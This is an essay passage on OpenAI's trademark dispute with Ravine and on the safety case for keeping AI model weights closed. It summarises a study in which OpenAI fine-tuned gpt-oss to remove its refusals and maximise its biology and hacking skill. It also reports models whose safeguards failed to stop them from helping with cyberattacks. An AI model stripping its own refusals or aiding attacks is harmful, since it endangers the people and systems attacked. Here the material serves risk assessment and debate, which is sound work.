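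At a hearing that August, Ravine's lawyer could point only to an OpenAI blog post as evidence of false advertising. "This is not a false advertising case", Gonzalez Rogers told him. "It's an incredible stretch." Courthouse News' *OpenAI makes bid to block counterclaims from company still using its name* reported that she compared Ravine's complaint to the one Musk had filed that month, calling it one of many in which people accuse successful companies of taking their ideas.

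In her written order of 25 September, the judge explained that false advertising law applies to statements that promote particular goods or services, and that Ravine had not identified one. He had also argued that the name would mislead customers into thinking OpenAI used open-source technology. His lawyer cited two people who had complained about it. But those two clearly knew that OpenAI was not open, and "knowledge and complaints do not equal confusion", she wrote, as quoted in The Fashion Law's *OpenAI Lands Partial Win in Trademark Lawsuit Against Same-Named Co* (2024).

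By that reasoning, the popularity of "ClosedAI" is poor evidence that OpenAI's name deceives anyone, because everyone who makes the joke has noticed the mismatch. A ChatGPT user who had assumed from the name that the code was public would have been a better witness, but Ravine did not produce one.

He tried again in October with more claims. The Fashion Law's *OpenAI Trademark at the Center of Ongoing Clash Between Same-Named Rivals* (2024) quotes his allegation that Altman had used openness only as a "recruiting strategy for the short and medium term". The wording closely matches Sutskever's email, so Musk probably took it from the correspondence with him that OpenAI had published.

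In February 2025 Gonzalez Rogers let Ravine's infringement claim against OpenAI proceed but dismissed his claims against Altman and Brockman personally, Courthouse News reported. The issue was now mainly whether customers confused the two companies, rather than whether they misunderstood OpenAI's technology.

OpenAI won the case later that year. In the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment*, Gonzalez Rogers cancelled Ravine's registration because he had misled the trademark office. To prove that he was using the name, he had submitted an image of a website called Hub, which did not exist when he first applied. His own employee had written the comments visible on it. Gonzalez Rogers also permanently barred Ravine from using "Open AI" or "open.ai" for AI products.

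OpenAI did not dispute that its name was descriptive, meaning that it describes a feature of what the company offers. In the United States, a business can own a descriptive name only if customers have come to connect it with that business, a connection lawyers call secondary meaning. The judge found that OpenAI's name had acquired secondary meaning by November 2022, when Ravine launched an AI image generator. By then, 3 million people were making 4 million images a day with OpenAI's DALL-E 2. One of Ravine's earlier collaboration tools had at most 37 users in the United States.

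She compared the dispute to one over the word "iPad". A small company had used "ipad" for a list-making website before Apple launched its tablet, then expanded into online storage under the same name after the tablet became famous. The company lost because using the name first for a list-making site did not entitle it to follow Apple into new products. Ravine had likewise moved from message boards into image generators and chatbots.

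OpenAI owns its name because customers recognise it as the name of a particular company. Gonzalez Rogers did not have to decide whether "open" accurately described OpenAI's technology, and her order does not discuss the question.

Ravine and his company filed a notice of appeal on 29 August 2025. They are challenging the finding that he intended to deceive the trademark office, according to Bloomberg Law's *Owner of 'open.ai' Domain Appeals Trademark Suit Loss to OpenAI* (2025). The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled yet.

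## Is it safer to keep AI models closed?

Judge Gonzalez Rogers never had to decide whether OpenAI had a good reason to keep its models closed. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, tried to give one in an interview with The Verge the day after GPT-4's release. Asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, he answered, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong."

His argument had three steps:

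1. AI will at some point become "extremely, unbelievably potent".
2. Anyone who wants to do a great deal of harm with it will then find that quite easy.
3. So it makes no sense to open-source it.

Few people would now dispute the first step. The second looked speculative in 2023 but looks much stronger today. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, rated the company's Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time OpenAI had given any model that rating. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each stage.

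But when Sutskever defended keeping GPT-4's details secret, he admitted to The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change. Analytics India Magazine's *Stop Questioning OpenAI’s Open-Source Policy* also reported that OpenAI's priority was staying ahead of competitors.

The argument could still be right despite his admission, since a company can have a selfish motive for doing something sensible. But the admission means the argument was mostly about later models. For GPT-4, OpenAI relied mainly on a reason its Charter had not mentioned.

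The blog post *Incoming hot take on this Verge article* used Sutskever's reasoning to argue that if AI is going to be too powerful for ordinary people to have, that is a strong reason not to let a for-profit company control it. Sutskever's argument shows at most that somebody should restrict access, and a public body could do that too.

The third step also assumes that keeping a model closed will keep its abilities away from dangerous people for long enough to matter, and that this protection is worth more than the scrutiny outsiders could provide. Sutskever did not defend either assumption in that answer.

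### What outsiders can check

William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, attacked the second assumption the same week. He told VentureBeat that OpenAI had every right as a company to keep GPT-4's details to itself, but that it was setting a bad precedent. He asked how outside researchers could suggest solutions if the model went wrong and they didn't know how it worked.

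OpenAI could reply that people can test a closed model without seeing inside it, and that it can privately give selected auditors more access. This answers part of the objection, but if OpenAI picks the auditors, everyone else has to trust its choice. Some research on how models work internally also requires the weights, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out. They wrote the paper for the safety organisation Concordia AI and for Z.AI, which makes the open-weight GLM models and so has an interest in the matter.

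Whether keeping a model closed is safer depends largely on what the company withholds. The safety case for withholding the weights is that while OpenAI holds them, it can make the model refuse certain requests, look for signs of abuse and close accounts. Once it publishes them, other people can train the refusals away, and OpenAI can't recall the copies.

Facts about training data are different, because nobody can run a model from a list of its sources. Sutskever told The Verge that "training data is technology", and that OpenAI kept it secret for much the same reason as the model's size. He had a point about detailed recipes, which could help a rival build a similar model, so someone who fears a race between AI companies might want to withhold them on safety grounds. But it is hard to see how anyone could misuse a list of the novels a model was trained on, or a figure for the electricity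 its training used. A company that keeps these secret needs some other justification, such as competition, privacy or the risk of lawsuits.

OpenAI is not unusual in this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, including data sources, energy use, risk tests and usage policies. OpenAI scored 35 out of 100, a little below the average of about 41. Google scored 41 and Anthropic 46, while Musk's xAI tied for last with 14.

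The comparison with Anthropic is the least flattering for OpenAI. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic disclosed everything OpenAI did except rewards for reporting flaws and a policy on keeping user data, and that it also disclosed information OpenAI did not. OpenAI had prepared its own report for the index, which tends to raise a company's score, while the researchers had to compile Anthropic's.

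Among the six companies that the index has covered every year, OpenAI also slipped from second in 2023 to fifth in 2025. Its score fell by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, though the researchers' tougher new questions may explain some of the drop. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), OpenAI, like Google and Amazon, earned no points for basic information about the model itself, such as its size and design.

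Companies that publish weights score higher on average, but some of the best-known ones are very secretive about everything else. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, both below OpenAI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the full account of training data that the strict definition of open source requires. So a researcher may learn no more about what went into a model from an open-weight company than from OpenAI.

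### People who never wanted openness

Some people who worried about AI thought OpenAI's original plan to share its work was a mistake. Scott Alexander, who now writes Astral Codex Ten, published *Should AI Be Open?* on his earlier blog in December 2015, six days after OpenAI's launch. Sutskever summarised the post in his 2016 email to Musk, so the criticism reached OpenAI's founders within weeks. Alexander imagined a race between a careful Dr. Good, who needs extra time to make a powerful AI safe, and a careless Dr. Amoral. If everyone shares their work, Dr. Good loses any lead, and "the most careless person in the world" sets the pace.

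Alexander acknowledged that if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, the bigger danger may be that one company or person has it all, and that sharing would help prevent this. He objected that OpenAI seemed to be betting on AI turning out this way.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expected more openness to be mostly good for society in the short term, but he worried about the period just before someone builds very advanced AI. If a safety precaution takes six months, a laboratory with a one-year lead can take it and still finish first, but a laboratory with a one-month lead can't. Sharing code and science shrinks the lead, so it could force any laboratory that wants to win to skip the precaution.

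Bostrom thought openness about safety measures and goals was probably good in both the short and long run. OpenAI's Charter also made an exception for safety research a year later.

People who held these views did not think OpenAI betrayed anything by closing its models, and many would have liked it to close them sooner. Their argument gives less support to OpenAI's other actions. Bostrom wanted the leading laboratory to have time to spare, but a company that sells its models in a competitive market is under pressure to use any lead to release the next one.

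### OpenAI publishes weights again

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning models. Eleven days later, Altman wrote in a Reddit Q&A that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that changing the strategy was not its highest priority.

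Altman said this less than two years after Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had called openness a mistake. Sutskever had since left the company. But a competitor had also just won a great deal of attention by publishing weights, so commercial pressure may have pushed OpenAI towards openness in 2025, much as it had pushed it towards secrecy in 2023. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from later that year, covers whether the move away from openness had even hurt OpenAI's business.

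OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025, under a licence that lets people use, change and sell them. Two days later it released GPT-5, a more capable model, but kept it closed.

Simon Willison, the developer who had tracked OpenAI's mission statements, thought the gpt-oss models were "really good", but other users complained that they refused too many harmless requests and knew too little about the world. On OpenAI's own test of questions about people, the larger model made up answers about half the time. OpenAI did not release the training data, so the models were not open source in the strict sense.

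Before the release, OpenAI tried to measure the danger. Developers had until then mostly reported how often their models refused harmful requests, which shows little about what happens once someone removes the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore took the role of a skilled group of attackers that could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

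OpenAI's researchers first trained the larger gpt-oss model with rewards for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it stayed about as capable as before. Then they trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, using a web browser and specialist data, and another at hacking, using 264 practice puzzles from security competitions.

The researchers compared the results with three open-weight models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. They chose o3 because OpenAI had already rated it below "High" risk, the level at which a model could, for example, give novices real help in making a known biological weapon.

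| | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's tests | Worse on all but one test | Generally the best, often by little |
| Biology, outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | About equal | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model |
| Hacking | Equal or worse on every test | Not compared |

In the hardest hacking tests, which simulated small computer networks, no model succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss would add at most a little to the biological capabilities already available. This conclusion helped OpenAI decide to release gpt-oss.

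OpenAI compared a specially trained gpt-oss with ordinary versions of its open-weight rivals, so it probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what open-weight models could already do. But a determined attacker might find better data or tools than OpenAI did, and OpenAI's scores were noisy. The model also did as well as o3 in outside biology tests, which is less reassuring than OpenAI's own results.

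The study relies on the idea of added risk, meaning the harm someone could do with a new model that they couldn't already do with search engines, existing open models or a paid service. Many defenders of open weights use the same idea. If the added risk is very small, withholding the model protects almost no one. This is a good reply to Sutskever's claim that sharing powerful AI is simply unwise, because it makes the wisdom of sharing depend on the model and on what else is available.

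Judging a model by how much risk it adds to existing open models has a weakness, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledged. Each release raises the baseline for the next one. Suppose companies agree to release any model that scores no more than 5 points above the best open model on a test of dangerous skills. Six releases could raise the score by 30 points, and every one would pass. So developers also need a fixed limit that applies however little the latest model adds.

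As far as is known, OpenAI has not released an open-weight model of similar importance since gpt-oss. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of the same models for sorting content by written rules. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a guest lecture at Harvard, includes a timeline of key open-weight models in which gpt-oss is OpenAI's only entry.

### Open-weight models in late 2026

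Other companies have continued to release open weights, and at least one is trying to make them less dangerous. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would not go beyond what freely available AI could already do.

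Moonshot also trained a version without this precaution. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, that version solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 81 percent for the released model and 33.3 percent for the previous model, K3. Removing the material therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, perhaps because much of hacking is ordinary programming skill.

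The precaution looks better when judged by added risk. It left K3.1 Pro slightly worse at hacking than DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which was already available and had scored 85.7 percent on the same test. K3.1 Pro would otherwise have been the better of the two at hacking.

Researchers disagree about how much this kind of filtering can achieve. Tse and colleagues consider it one of the most durable defences, because an attacker can't easily recover knowledge the model never had. They cite studies in which filtered models resisted harmful retraining much better than models that developers had tried to fix afterwards. But an attacker can still give the model the missing information, such as by letting it search the web. And when OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on its biology scores.

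Ordinary safeguards offer less protection. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 in July and found it far behind the leading US models at hacking, but its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, The Decoder reported. In October, the research group Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates (*Open-weight models*). Z.AI had released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners, then more widely, and later as weights. OpenAI also released GPT-2 in stages, but the danger is now much easier to demonstrate.

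The time a company gains by staying closed depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this by finding the first day a public closed model had matched each open model's overall score. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, put the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

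The real gap may be longer. As Raschka noted, companies often have stronger models than they have released. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones. Judging by K3, open models may be even further behind at hacking. But if open-weight models match Astra after the usual delay, one with similar overall abilities could appear by early 2027.

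So withholding the weights of a model like Astra probably gives defenders some months to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool that nobody can switch off. That helps a lot if they use the time well, but the safety reason for secrecy lasts only as long as the delay. Anyone can now download models far better than GPT-4, yet OpenAI does not appear to have published the details it left out of the GPT-4 report.
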